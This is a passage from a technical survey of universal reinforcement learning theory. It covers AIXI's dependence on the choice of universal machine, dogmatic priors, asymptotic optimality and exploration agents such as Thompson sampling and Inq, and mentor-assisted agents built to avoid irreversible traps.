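On U, for example, a program might give a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 0. On U′ this program has two equally likely versions in the first cycle, one rewarding action 1 and the other rewarding action 0, so both actions have an expected reward of 1/2. The agent may learn s₁ from the result of the first cycle, but the next cycle depends on s₂, which it still knows nothing about. The same argument works for every program and cycle, so the agent's actions have no effect on the percepts it expects. Leike and Hutter call the resulting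 universal prior the indifference prior.

U′ is still universal, because it behaves like U after reading m zeros. But every program on U′ is longer than m bits, and a machine designed to make an agent indifferent over one lifetime does not do so over a longer one. Prediction is similarly weak when the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, because Solomonoff's error bound then does not rule out an error at each of the first m steps.

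### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's other construction also works for an agent that lives forever. It can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, however foolish. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let ν be an environment that gives the same percepts as ξ for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν pays 0 in that cycle and forever after, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. Since π is computable, ν belongs to the class of environments that AIXI considers. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

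ξ′ = (1/2)ν + (ε/2)ξ.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior gives positive weight to every environment in ξ, so it is also a universal mixture, and some universal machine generates it.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so ν(h) = ξ(h) for each history h. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of ν is

(1/2)ν(h) / [(1/2)ν(h) + (ε/2)ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε).

The history cancels out, so no percept the agent receives while it follows π can change these weights. If ε = 0.01, ν has a weight of about 0.9901 both at the start and after a billion cycles, and ξ has the remaining 0.0099.

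Now suppose the agent considers deviating. Under ν, it would receive nothing from then on. Under ξ, it could receive at most the maximum value of 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most

0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099.

ν and ξ make the same predictions for π, so the value of following π is whatever ξ predicts π will earn. As long as this value is more than 0.01, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. If π earns 0.3 in every cycle and another policy would earn 1, the agent keeps following π and earning 0.3 for the rest of its life. It may deviate only if it comes to expect less than about 0.01 from π, because it then has little to lose.

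AIXI's value can be brought within any chosen tolerance of π's by making AIXI follow π for k cycles, where k is large enough that later rewards hardly matter. There are only finitely many histories of length k or less, and π has positive value under ξ after each of them. If ε is smaller than all of these values, AIXI follows π for at least k cycles. The values of the two policies then differ by less than the tolerance in every environment, including uncomputable ones. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the same method can enforce any policy, because a finite table can store the policy's actions.

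### Why prediction survives a bad machine

The universal priors of any two universal machines agree to within a constant factor. *Realism about the external world* (2026) reports that researchers in algorithmic information theory therefore treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant and prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. But the constants can be very large. If translating between two machines changes program lengths by up to c bits, the normalised prior weights can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a trillion for c = 20. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that a predictor trained on data from one machine keeps the same form of guarantee under another machine's prior, but with constants that grow exponentially with c.

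A bad machine does only limited damage to a predictor, because the predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted and can correct its beliefs. In the dogmatic prior, however, ν is false only about actions that the agent never takes. While the agent follows π, ξ′(h) is 0.505 times ξ(h), so its total log loss over its lifetime exceeds that of ξ by less than one bit. The agent therefore predicts its own experience very well, but it may give up almost all the reward it could have earned.

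An invariance theorem for action would have to limit how much reward an agent can lose when the machine changes, much as the existing theorem limits the change in complexity. The dogmatic prior shows that no such theorem exists for AIXI. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as the notable example of one that keeps AIXI from learning to act optimally.

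### Which optimality results remain

Legg-Hutter intelligence depends on the universal machine used to define it. A version of AIXI that minimises expected reward gets the lowest possible score. A computable policy can come close to this score by storing that agent's first actions in a table. With a discount factor of 0.99, storing 459 cycles brings the policy within 0.01 of the minimum, although the table would be impossibly large. A dogmatic prior can then make AIXI follow this policy, so AIXI with one universal machine can score close to the minimum on a measure that uses another.

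The same thing can happen if AIXI stays as it is and the measure changes. Suppose AIXI's first action on the original machine is to press left. Let ν be an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts by pressing left and 1 forever if it starts by pressing right. In the mixture 0.999ν + 0.001ξ, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every agent that presses right first scores at least 0.999. Machines can also be chosen so that doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The upper bound that Genewein and colleagues describe therefore holds for each machine, but the agent that reaches it on one machine can score near the minimum on another.

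Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Suppose a policy π were not. Then another policy would do at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, so the two must act differently after some history that both can produce. Consider an environment that reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as π would and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than π there, which is a contradiction. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. Balanced Pareto optimality amounts to having the highest Legg-Hutter score, so it depends on the universal machine.

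Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies does not guarantee that AIXI will converge to optimal behaviour, although Legg (2008) wrote in *Machine Super Intelligence* that universal agents provably do so wherever this is possible for a general agent. The theorem concerns an agent whose mixture covers only a suitable class of environments, such as ergodic Markov decision processes, and Hutter had noted in 2003 that this means a different agent for each class. AIXI's mixture also includes environments with hells, from which the agent cannot return. With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can pull the same poor arm of a bandit forever. In sequence prediction, it can follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing. An agent that considers only ergodic processes is safe from this if its horizon grows without limit, because these processes contain no hells.

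Sequence prediction with a horizon of one cycle is also safe. Leike and Hutter explain that such an agent is too focused on immediate reward for the threat of hell to deter it. This follows from the inequality above. Once the agent is nearly certain the policy's next guess is wrong, following the policy is worth less than ε in that cycle, so the agent risks almost nothing by guessing the other bit.

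Leike and Hutter conclude that no nontrivial optimality result for AIXI is independent of the machine, and they call AIXI a "relative theory".

### Contrived machines and natural ones

Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program would rule out the indifference prior for long lifetimes, but not dogmatic priors. The indifference prior's machine needs m extra bits to imitate the original, which is a million bits for a lifetime of a million cycles. By Leike and Hutter's calculation, the dogmatic machine for ε = 0.01 needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the original. The original can imitate the dogmatic machine with a program little longer than the combined programs for the original machine, π and ε, which is short if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing. The requirement also leaves open which machine should be the standard.

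Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to remove the choice of universal machine by weighting each machine according to how easily others can imitate it. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. For example, an ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to imitate one that has a random million-bit string built in, while the second machine may need only one bit to imitate the first. Suppose we feed a universal machine one random bit, after which it behaves like some other machine. We then feed that machine another random bit, and so on, considering only universal machines. If this random walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time spent at each machine would be a natural weight for it.

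Müller proved that no such stable pattern exists for the set of all universal machines. There is an endless series of machines along which the probability of each turning into the next keeps rising, so the walk can follow the series and never return. Müller compares this to a computer virus that keeps making slightly modified copies of itself.

A further, more general argument starts by relabelling the outputs of every machine by some computable rule, such as swapping all 0s and 1s. The relabelled machines imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so weights based on imitation must treat a string and its relabelled versions alike. With enough such rules, infinitely many strings would need the same probability, which must then be zero. The walk does settle down for some restricted sets of machines, but relabelling such a set produces another that could equally be called natural. Müller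 gives the example of a box of gas, whose state one could record by listing the particles' positions before their velocities or after them. Neither order is the correct one, and Müller concludes that every attempt to completely remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

People could agree on a machine without proving that it is uniquely natural. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", a choice that people settle on because it stands out. A shared machine would keep the constants in prediction bounds small and let researchers compare Legg-Hutter scores, but it would not by itself stop AIXI from being dogmatic. Young points out that a class of machines with desirable properties for induction could not allow arbitrary weights on universal mixtures. Leike and Hutter need such arbitrary weights to construct a dogmatic prior.

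A simple machine may avoid extreme dogma. Changing a 0 to a 1 turns a program that punishes every departure from π into one that rewards every departure, so the two programs should have similar lengths and weights, and their effects should partly cancel. By contrast, the dogmatic prior for ε = 0.01 gives the punishing environment 100 times as much weight as the whole of ξ. The symmetry between the two programs suggests that the worst cases are avoidable, but it does not prove that AIXI would do well on any particular machine. In 2016, Leike still described the search for a natural machine as unfinished.

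Training data can also help. If the agent's history already includes a departure from π that earned a reward, ν is refuted and its weight falls to zero. But a dogmatic prior can be built around the training data by choosing a policy that agrees with the data and acts foolishly afterwards. Training therefore helps if the machine was chosen without regard to the data, but it gives no guarantee for all machines.

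Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards before it has learned enough to correct its prior. They suggest adding a component that makes the agent explore even when exploring looks unwise under its prior. On any universal machine, such an agent would eventually find out whether departing from π really leads to hell, but if it does, the agent will be stuck there.

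## Exploration and learning to act optimally

A Bayes-optimal agent learns to predict the results of its own actions, but it may never find out what reward other actions would have earned. To learn the best policy in every environment it considers possible, an agent has to keep testing actions that look worse. These tests reduce its reward, so the agent must run enough of them to learn without spending most of its time on them.

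### Three meanings of "eventually optimal"

Let an agent's shortfall in cycle t be the optimal value minus the value of its own policy. Both values are for the true environment and start from the history the agent has actually produced. A policy is asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if its shortfall goes to zero in every one of them, in one of three senses:

- **Strong:** the shortfall goes to zero with probability 1.
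- **In mean:** the expected shortfall goes to zero.
- **Weak:** the average of the shortfalls in cycles 1 to t goes to zero with probability 1.

Suppose a good arm always pays 1, a bad arm always pays 0, and γ = 0.9. An agent that pulls the bad arm only in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, because these cycles become rare. It is not strongly optimal or optimal in mean, because its shortfall in each of these cycles is at least 0.1.

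An agent that pulls the bad arm with probability 1/t in cycle t also makes infinitely many bad pulls, yet it is strongly optimal. Value averages over the agent's future random choices, so a bad pull with probability 1/t lowers the value by at most 1/t. If the agent always makes its bad pulls in pairs, it is no longer strongly optimal. After the first pull of a pair, the second is certain, so the shortfall is again at least 0.1. The agent remains optimal in mean because the probability of being halfway through a pair goes to zero.

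Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean, but Leike notes that neither of those implies the other. For example, suppose that for each n, an agent has probability 1/n of choosing the bad arm throughout cycles 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. The agent is optimal in mean, but not weakly optimal, because infinitely often it will have spent half of its cycles so far on the bad arm.

### Why a Bayes-optimal agent stops exploring

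Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments, as Lattimore and Hutter recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Orseau disproved this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (2010) and extended the negative result to any fixed prior. Leike gives a short proof of a later version of the result, from Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013).

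In an example environment μ, a safe action always pays 0.5. The only other action leads into a corridor that pays nothing and eventually returns to the start. The corridor is so long that entering it in cycle t is worth at most 1/t. The agent gives μ a prior weight of 0.01. Since μ is deterministic, this weight never falls if μ is the true environment. Whenever the agent is at the start, it can therefore expect at least 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from always taking the safe action.

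Suppose the agent entered the corridor infinitely often. The true value of its policy at those moments would approach zero. By on-policy convergence, the value it expected would also approach zero and eventually fall below 0.005. The agent would then prefer the safe action, which contradicts the assumption that it keeps entering the corridor. It must therefore stop exploring after some cycle T.

Let ν be an environment that matches μ until cycle T, after which the exploratory action gives a reward of 1 in every cycle. The agent sees the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it keeps taking the safe action and has a shortfall of 0.5 forever. Since ν is computable, it belongs to AIXI's class.

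Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Unlike the dogmatic prior, the effect does not require a specially built universal machine. The agent also acts rationally given its own beliefs, because it considers a change in the corridor too unlikely to be worth checking for.

The problem is exploration, not Bayesian learning. Leike points out that a Bayes-optimal agent can learn to act optimally from the history of another policy that explores enough. The agent could therefore gather information for a while before switching to collecting rewards, but it cannot check when it has learned enough to switch because it doesn't know the true environment.

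### Limits on deterministic agents

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments if the discount weights are computable. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 0.5, "down" always gives 0, and γ = 0.99. A run of 29 downs reduces the value at its start from 0.5 to at most 0.37, so a strongly optimal agent can make only finitely many such runs. A second environment is identical except that, after the agent's last such run, another 29 consecutive downs would make every later down give a reward of 1. The agent never makes another such run, so it never discovers this. Its value stays at or below 0.5, although choosing down from then on would be worth about 0.75.

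A computable deterministic policy cannot even be weakly optimal, because for any such policy there is a computable environment that gives reward 0 whenever the agent follows the policy and reward 1 whenever it does anything else. Putnam used the same diagonal method against computable predictors.

Whether a weakly optimal policy exists also depends on the discount weights. With weights 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal. Suppose the action up gives a reward of 0.5 and down gives 0.25. In cycle t, about half of the remaining weight lies beyond cycle 2t, so choosing down from t to 2t is worthwhile if it unlocks a reward of 1 afterwards. But by the end of such a run, it makes up half of all cycles so far. If it unlocks nothing, it leaves the agent's average value more than 1/64 below the optimum. Where no run unlocks anything, a weakly optimal agent can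 therefore make only finitely many of them, so it misses the reward in an environment where only a later run unlocks it.

The same weights help a Bayes-optimal agent in ergodic Markov decision processes, because the agent's horizon grows while the time it needs to explore stays fixed. In the class of all computable environments, however, the time needed to explore can grow as fast as the horizon.

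### Exploring in bursts

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for all deterministic computable environments. The agent has a list of these environments and normally acts as if the first one that fits its history were true. In cycle t it starts exploring with probability 1/t, taking random actions for about ln t cycles. It explores for about a hundred of its first million cycles.

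The agent changes its model finitely many times, because it only moves down the list and never passes the true environment. If the final model led to poor actions, some burst would eventually follow the best policy for long enough to refute it. With two actions, a random burst matches any particular sequence of 20 actions about once in a million attempts, and the agent makes infinitely many attempts. The bursts must grow so that they eventually outlast the effective horizon, because an agent that explored for only one cycle at a time could miss rewards that take several steps to reach.

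Lattimore and Hutter add that a suitable fixed sequence could replace the random choices. The agent is uncomputable either way, partly because no program can list all the computable environments and no others.

### Thompson sampling

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends Thompson's bandit rule to any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones. The agent draws one environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. The tolerance used to define the horizon shrinks towards zero over time. If the class contains the true environment, the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean. The only condition on the discount weights is that their sum is finite.

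In deterministic environments, the reason is fairly simple. If the agent draws an environment that predicts too much reward, it receives less than predicted and that environment loses posterior weight. An environment that predicts too little reward may keep its weight while the agent follows the policy that is optimal for it. But the true environment keeps enough weight that the agent continues to draw it or others with nearly optimal policies. The agent then receives more reward than the low predictions, so the environments that made them lose weight too. In random environments, bad luck can make a correct prediction look false, so Leike and colleagues use a different, statistical proof.

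Following each draw for a whole horizon lets the agent find rewards that take many steps to reach, but it also prevents strong optimality. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 0.5, and an unrewarded two-step detour might lead to something better from some unknown cycle onwards. The agent tries the detour infinitely often. If the detour is useless and γ = 0.9, then after one step, turning back has a value of 0.45, but the agent has committed to the second step, so its policy has a value of at most 0.405.

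Thompson sampling can also explore far more than a Bayes-optimal agent would. Suppose one arm always pays 0.99, one of another 100 arms always pays 1, and the remaining 99 pay nothing. Over 100 cycles, an agent that knows all this except which arm pays 1 should always pull the first arm, which earns a total of only 1 less than always pulling the best arm. If it uses Thompson sampling and draws a new sample from its posterior after every pull, it will try about 50 worthless arms on average before finding the best one.

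In other cases the two agents behave almost identically. AIXI's class of lower semicomputable environments contains the mixture ξ itself, so the agent can give ξ a prior weight of 0.99. This weight never changes, so the agent follows AIXI's policy in 99% of draws. The theorem still applies because the remaining draws provide enough exploration for the policy to improve.

### Regret and recoverable mistakes

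The regret of a policy over m cycles is the highest expected total reward any policy could earn in those cycles, minus the policy's own expected total. It ignores discounting. In the earlier example of the red and blue buttons, an agent that presses the wrong one has regret m.

Leike and colleagues therefore limit their regret result to recoverable environments. In these environments, if one agent always acts optimally and another follows the worst policy before switching to the best one in cycle t, the difference between their expected values in cycle t goes to zero as t grows.

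In such an environment, any agent that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret, meaning its regret per cycle goes to zero. This result requires that the discount weights are positive and never increase, and that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret under these conditions.

Geometric discounting satisfies the conditions on the weights but makes it hard for an environment to be recoverable. Suppose the agent normally earns 1 per cycle but earns nothing for ten cycles after a mistake. With γ = 0.9, a mistake at any age reduces its value to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of normal, so the environment is not recoverable. With weights e^(−√t)/√t, the horizon keeps growing, so the same mistake reduces the agent's value by about 5% in cycle 10,000 and 0.5% in cycle 1,000,000.

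The converse of the theorem is false. An agent that pulls the bad arm in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not optimal in mean, but its regret grows only logarithmically in m.

### Acting on the best case

An optimistic agent acts as if it were in the most favourable environment it still considers plausible. Leike credits Peter Sunehag and Hutter with showing that optimism can also produce asymptotic optimality.

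The simplest case is a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent chooses the environment with the highest optimal value and follows the best policy for it until a percept contradicts that environment, then chooses again. Each contradiction removes an environment from the list, so the contradictions eventually stop. After that, the agent receives exactly what its chosen environment predicts. The value it obtains is at least the optimal value in the true environment, because the true environment was also available to choose. The policy is therefore optimal from then on.

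In the earlier choice between a safe arm and an uncertain one, an optimistic agent tries the uncertain arm even if the probability that it pays is one in a million. If the arm pays nothing, the agent loses 0.5 and returns to the safe arm. Prior weights do not affect its choice, so a dogmatic prior cannot stop it from trying other actions. With an infinite list, however, the agent might never run out of environments in which it could get more reward, so this proof no longer applies.

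### Seeking information instead of reward

Orseau also proposed knowledge-seeking agents, which plan like a Bayes-optimal agent but maximise information instead of reward. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare several versions. An entropy-seeking agent values a percept e at −log₂ ξ(e | ha), so it looks for percepts that it considers improbable. An information-seeking agent values the reduction in its uncertainty about the environment, measured by the entropy of the posterior:

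Σ w(ν | h) log₂(1/w(ν | h)), summed over all ν in the class.

The entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents behave alike in deterministic environments but not in random ones. Suppose an agent can either watch a toss of a coin it knows to be fair or carry out a test that shows which of two environments is true. If the environments have weights 0.9 and 0.1, the test has an expected value of 0.47 bits for both agents. The coin toss has a value of 1 bit for the entropy-seeking agent and zero for the information-seeking one. An entropy-seeking agent can therefore keep choosing to watch random noise indefinitely.

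An information-seeking agent eventually learns to predict the results of all actions, including those it does not take. But it ignores reward, so Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines it with a Bayes-optimal agent that uses what it learns. BayesExp follows the best information-seeking policy for one effective horizon whenever that policy's expected information gain over the horizon exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. The threshold shrinks as the agent ages. Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly optimal in any countable class if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age and the threshold shrinks slowly enough.

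### Inq

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, introduce the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. In each cycle, Inq either takes the Bayes-optimal action or takes a step of an exploratory expedition. An expedition of length m is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. Inq takes the next step of a given expedition with probability

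min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × the expedition's expected information gain},

where η is a positive constant. The limits 1/(m²(m + 1)) ensure that the probabilities for all expeditions add up to at most 1.

Inq considers expeditions that began in earlier cycles as well as new ones, so it has some chance of completing each expedition. But it decides again in every cycle whether to continue. The probability of choosing a three-step expedition is at most 1/36 at each step, so the chance of choosing it three times in a row is at most 1 in 46,656. Long expeditions are therefore rare, but Inq avoids the commitment that prevents Thompson sampling from being strongly optimal.

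The proof requires a prior with finite entropy, because this entropy bounds the information an agent can expect to gain over its life. The usual weights 2^(−K(ν)) have infinite entropy, so Inq uses weights proportional to 2^(−(1+ε)K(ν)) for some ε > 0.

For example, suppose the prior has an entropy of 10 bits and η = 1. If a three-step expedition has an expected gain of 0.1 bits, Inq completes it with probability at least 1/46,656, so each such opportunity adds at least 0.1/46,656 bits to Inq's expected lifetime gain. That lifetime gain cannot exceed 10 bits, so the expected number of separate opportunities under Inq's mixture is at most about 4.7 million. By dominance, the expected number in the true environment μ is at most 1/w(μ) times as large. The expected gain from expeditions of any fixed length must therefore go to zero with probability 1, and so must the probability of exploring.

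The posterior weight of the true environment stays above some positive number, so if even the most informative expedition of a given length is expected to yield almost no information, the mixture and the true environment must assign nearly the same probabilities to the results of every plan of that length. The Bayes-optimal action is then nearly the best one, and Inq takes it almost all the time. Inq is therefore strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its effective horizon is bounded.

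Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in this class. They also note that no computable policy can be, even one that makes random choices. For a finite class of environments, Inq can be computable.

The table compares the agents. Every guarantee also assumes that the class contains the true environment.

| Agent | Randomised? | Guarantee | Assumptions |
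|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal agent | No | Fails even weak optimality over all computable environments | Any fixed prior with positive weights |
| Burst explorer | Yes | Weak | Deterministic computable environments, geometric discounting |
| Thompson sampling | Yes | In mean; sublinear regret if the environment is recoverable | Countable class; extra discount conditions for regret |
| Optimistic agent | No | Optimal after finitely many contradictions | Finite class of deterministic environments |
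| Information-seeking agent | No | Learns to predict the results of all actions, but does not maximise reward | Countable class; information gain must have a finite total or a limited horizon |
| BayesExp | No | Weak | Countable class, horizon that grows more slowly than age |
| Inq | Yes | Strong | Countable class, finite-entropy prior, bounded horizon |

### Tests in small mazes

*AIXIjs* (2017) presented software for many of these agents. Its author, Aslanides, knew of no earlier experiments that compared them in non-trivial settings. Aslanides and colleagues used the software to test approximate versions of the agents in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid, averaging the results over 50 runs. The agent could see only which neighbouring tiles were walls. It lost 1 point for walking on an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. One tile gave 100 points with probability 0.75 in each cycle the agent spent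 there.

The Bayes-optimal agent effectively stopped exploring after about 150 cycles. It explored more and earned more when it was uncertain about the layout of the maze and not just the location of the reward. In one larger maze, it settled for a poor source of reward and never found a better one.

Thompson sampling usually did worse than the Bayes-optimal agent, despite its stronger guarantee. It picked one possible location for the reward, went there and waited, while the Bayes-optimal agent kept moving through unexplored tiles. It also struggled when the location it picked was more than six steps away, because the software planned only six steps ahead. The gap narrowed when the agents planned ten steps ahead and had equal computing time, since planning for one environment takes less computation than planning for a mixture.

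The random reward tile attracted the entropy-seeking agents because it was a source of noise. The information-seeking agent explored best, especially when the layout was unknown. In one run, it covered more than 90% of the maze in 440 cycles.

Cohen and colleagues later tested Inq with the same software. On a 10 × 10 grid, Inq performed about as well as Thompson sampling and BayesExp. On a 20 × 20 grid, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling.

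These experiments test the theorems only loosely. Both studies used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the effective horizon far longer than the six steps the agents planned. Also, exploring a maze well mostly means visiting new tiles, which is much easier than finding rewards that appear only after a particular long sequence of actions.

### Whether a distant guarantee matters

Asymptotic optimality matters little to a newly started agent that discounts the future. With γ = 0.99, rewards after cycle 1,000 carry about 0.004% of the total discount weight at the start. Under the agent's own prior, exploring more than the Bayes-optimal policy does cannot raise expected value and usually lowers it.

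The guarantee matters more to a designer who doubts the agent's prior. Aslanides and colleagues wrote in 2017 that weak asymptotic optimality was the only known criterion for general environments that was neither trivial, like Pareto optimality, nor subjective, like Bayes-optimality.

Strong asymptotic optimality allows any finite amount of bad behaviour. An agent could act foolishly for a billion cycles, then switch to Inq and still be strongly asymptotically optimal. A guaranteed rate of learning would rule this out, but Leike and colleagues think such rates are probably impossible for classes of environments this broad. Their regret bound gives equal weight to early and late rewards, but it also sets no limit on the loss by any particular cycle. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that in practice people usually care about more immediate behaviour.

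Asymptotic optimality also does not penalise an agent for disasters it cannot undo, because it compares the agent only with the best policy from its current history. An agent that enters a hell in its first cycle and receives 0 forever counts as strongly asymptotically optimal, since no action could earn more from then on. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case it contains hidden treasure.

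## Irreversible mistakes and help from a mentor

A trap is a situation in which no later action can recover lost reward. Suppose the two-arm problem contains one. The safe arm still gives 0.5 every time, and the uncertain arm still gives 1 every time with prior weight 0.4. But with weight 0.6, pulling the uncertain arm even once breaks both arms, and the agent receives 0 from then on. With n cycles left, trying the uncertain arm has an expected total reward of 0.4n, while always using the safe arm gives 0.5n. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore never tries the uncertain arm, however large n is, and never learns which possibility is true.

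In the original problem, ten cycles were enough to make trying the risky arm worthwhile, because the agent could return to the safe arm after a failure. Here it can't return, so it learns that the arm is bad too late to use the information. A reliable warning from elsewhere would still be worth up to 0.2 per cycle. An agent that knew the true environment in advance would expect 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 per cycle, compared with 0.5 from always choosing the safe arm.

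The agent's caution depends entirely on its prior. If the environment where the uncertain arm gives reward had weight 0.6, the agent would pull that arm at once and lose everything with probability 0.4.

Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that traps make sublinear regret impossible even for a finite class of environments, as with the red and blue buttons. Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning avoid this problem by assuming that no mistake is fatal or by allowing many fatal mistakes during training.

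### Why asymptotically optimal agents fall into traps

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent eventually tries everything. If a situation keeps recurring and a program can recognise it, then for any computable policy and any number m, the agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for m consecutive steps from that situation infinitely often. It therefore carries out every finite sequence of actions there, including destructive ones.

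The proof assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value does not approach the maximum of 1. Suppose that, in some recurring situation, the agent presses a lever three times in a row on exactly five occasions and never again. Let ν be an environment that matches the true one until the sixth occasion, then gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent never reaches the sixth occasion, so it sees the same percepts in both environments. But the same argument applied to shorter sequences shows that it still presses the lever twice in a row infinitely often. Each time, it is one press away from heaven in ν, where the optimal value is 1. Its own value stays below 1 by a fixed amount, so it is not strongly optimal in ν, which is a contradiction.

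Suppose that, in some recurring situation, a computable policy would destroy the agent within a fixed number of cycles with probability at least 0.01. The agent follows that policy infinitely often, and its chance of surviving 1,000 separate attempts is at most about 0.004%. The same reasoning applies to other events, so with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that such situations stop recurring. Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated if its destruction becomes inaccessible, because a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself would have lost most of its normal abilities.

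The theorem does not cover dangerous opportunities that arise only a few times. For weakly optimal agents, it covers only situations that make up a positive share of all cycles. However, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything in this way even if there is a heaven.

An agent that explores enough to be sure of learning the best policy will eventually destroy or incapacitate itself if the danger persists, but an agent that avoids the danger may miss something much better. As a child, one of the theorem's authors wondered whether he would fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out all the time. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable that AIXI may stop exploring.

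### Letting a mentor explore

Outside knowledge can resolve the dilemma. Cohen and colleagues give the example of parents, who let a child risk breaking an arm but not a neck. Their agent Mentee resembles Inq, but it explores by handing control to a mentor. It is more likely to do this when it expects to learn more about the environment or the mentor's policy. As with Inq's expeditions, the probability of handing over control goes to zero.

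Mentee's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. This requires a bounded effective horizon and hypotheses that include the true environment and the mentor's true policy. The mentor must avoid traps, because Mentee relies on it to explore safely, but it need not be good at the task.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on 10 × 10 grids in which some tiles were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7% of cycles.

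However, only Mentee's exploration is safe. The rest of the time, it maximises expected reward under its own beliefs, and a false belief could still lead it into a trap.

### Planning for the worst case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that is also cautious when it acts on its own. The agent adds environments to a set in order of posterior weight, highest first, until their total weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across this set. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it samples one environment and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. It hands control to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

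Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. It also tends not to cause events that have never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be an environment that matches the true environment μ until E happens, then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, no percept can distinguish the two, so the weight of μ_E remains a fixed fraction c of the weight of μ. If β is close enough to 1, the agent keeps μ_E on its list, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either chooses another action or asks the mentor. μ_E is the same kind of hell that makes AIXI follow a foolish policy under a dogmatic prior, but here it deters the agent from causing E.

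The probability that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most (1 − β)/(c × w(μ)). If w(μ) = 0.01 and c = 0.001, β must be above 0.9999999 to keep this bound below 1%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while beforehand can help, because it may raise w(μ). The class must also contain μ_E, which requires a program that can check for E within the class's limits on computation. If the class does not contain μ, w(μ) is zero and the bound gives no protection.

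### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from an ordinary Bayes-optimal policy by changing the rewards in its prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also includes environments that give a large negative reward, −L. All the rewards the agent receives are near the top of the range it considers possible, so it has little to gain from a new plan and much to lose.

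For example, let L = 1,000, and suppose a familiar routine earns 0.6 in every cycle. A new plan would earn 1 forever with probability 0.999 and −1,000 forever with probability 0.001. Its value is 0.999 − 1 = −0.001, so the agent keeps to the routine. If the worst reward in the prior were 0, the plan would be worth 0.999 and the agent would adopt it.

The agent hands control to a mentor for one cycle whenever the highest value it can expect is −1 or less. True rewards are never negative, so such a low prediction suggests that the agent's experience does not cover its current situation.

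The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, to learn from strategies the mentors know. In cycle t, it starts a random handover with probability t^(−1/3), picks one of its mentors and follows that mentor for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) cycles. Random handovers slowly become rarer. With γ = 0.9, mentors are in control more than half of the time around cycle 1,000, about a fifth around cycle one million and 3% around cycle one billion.

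Handovers caused by low predictions are limited in total. Their expected number is at most

L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ)),

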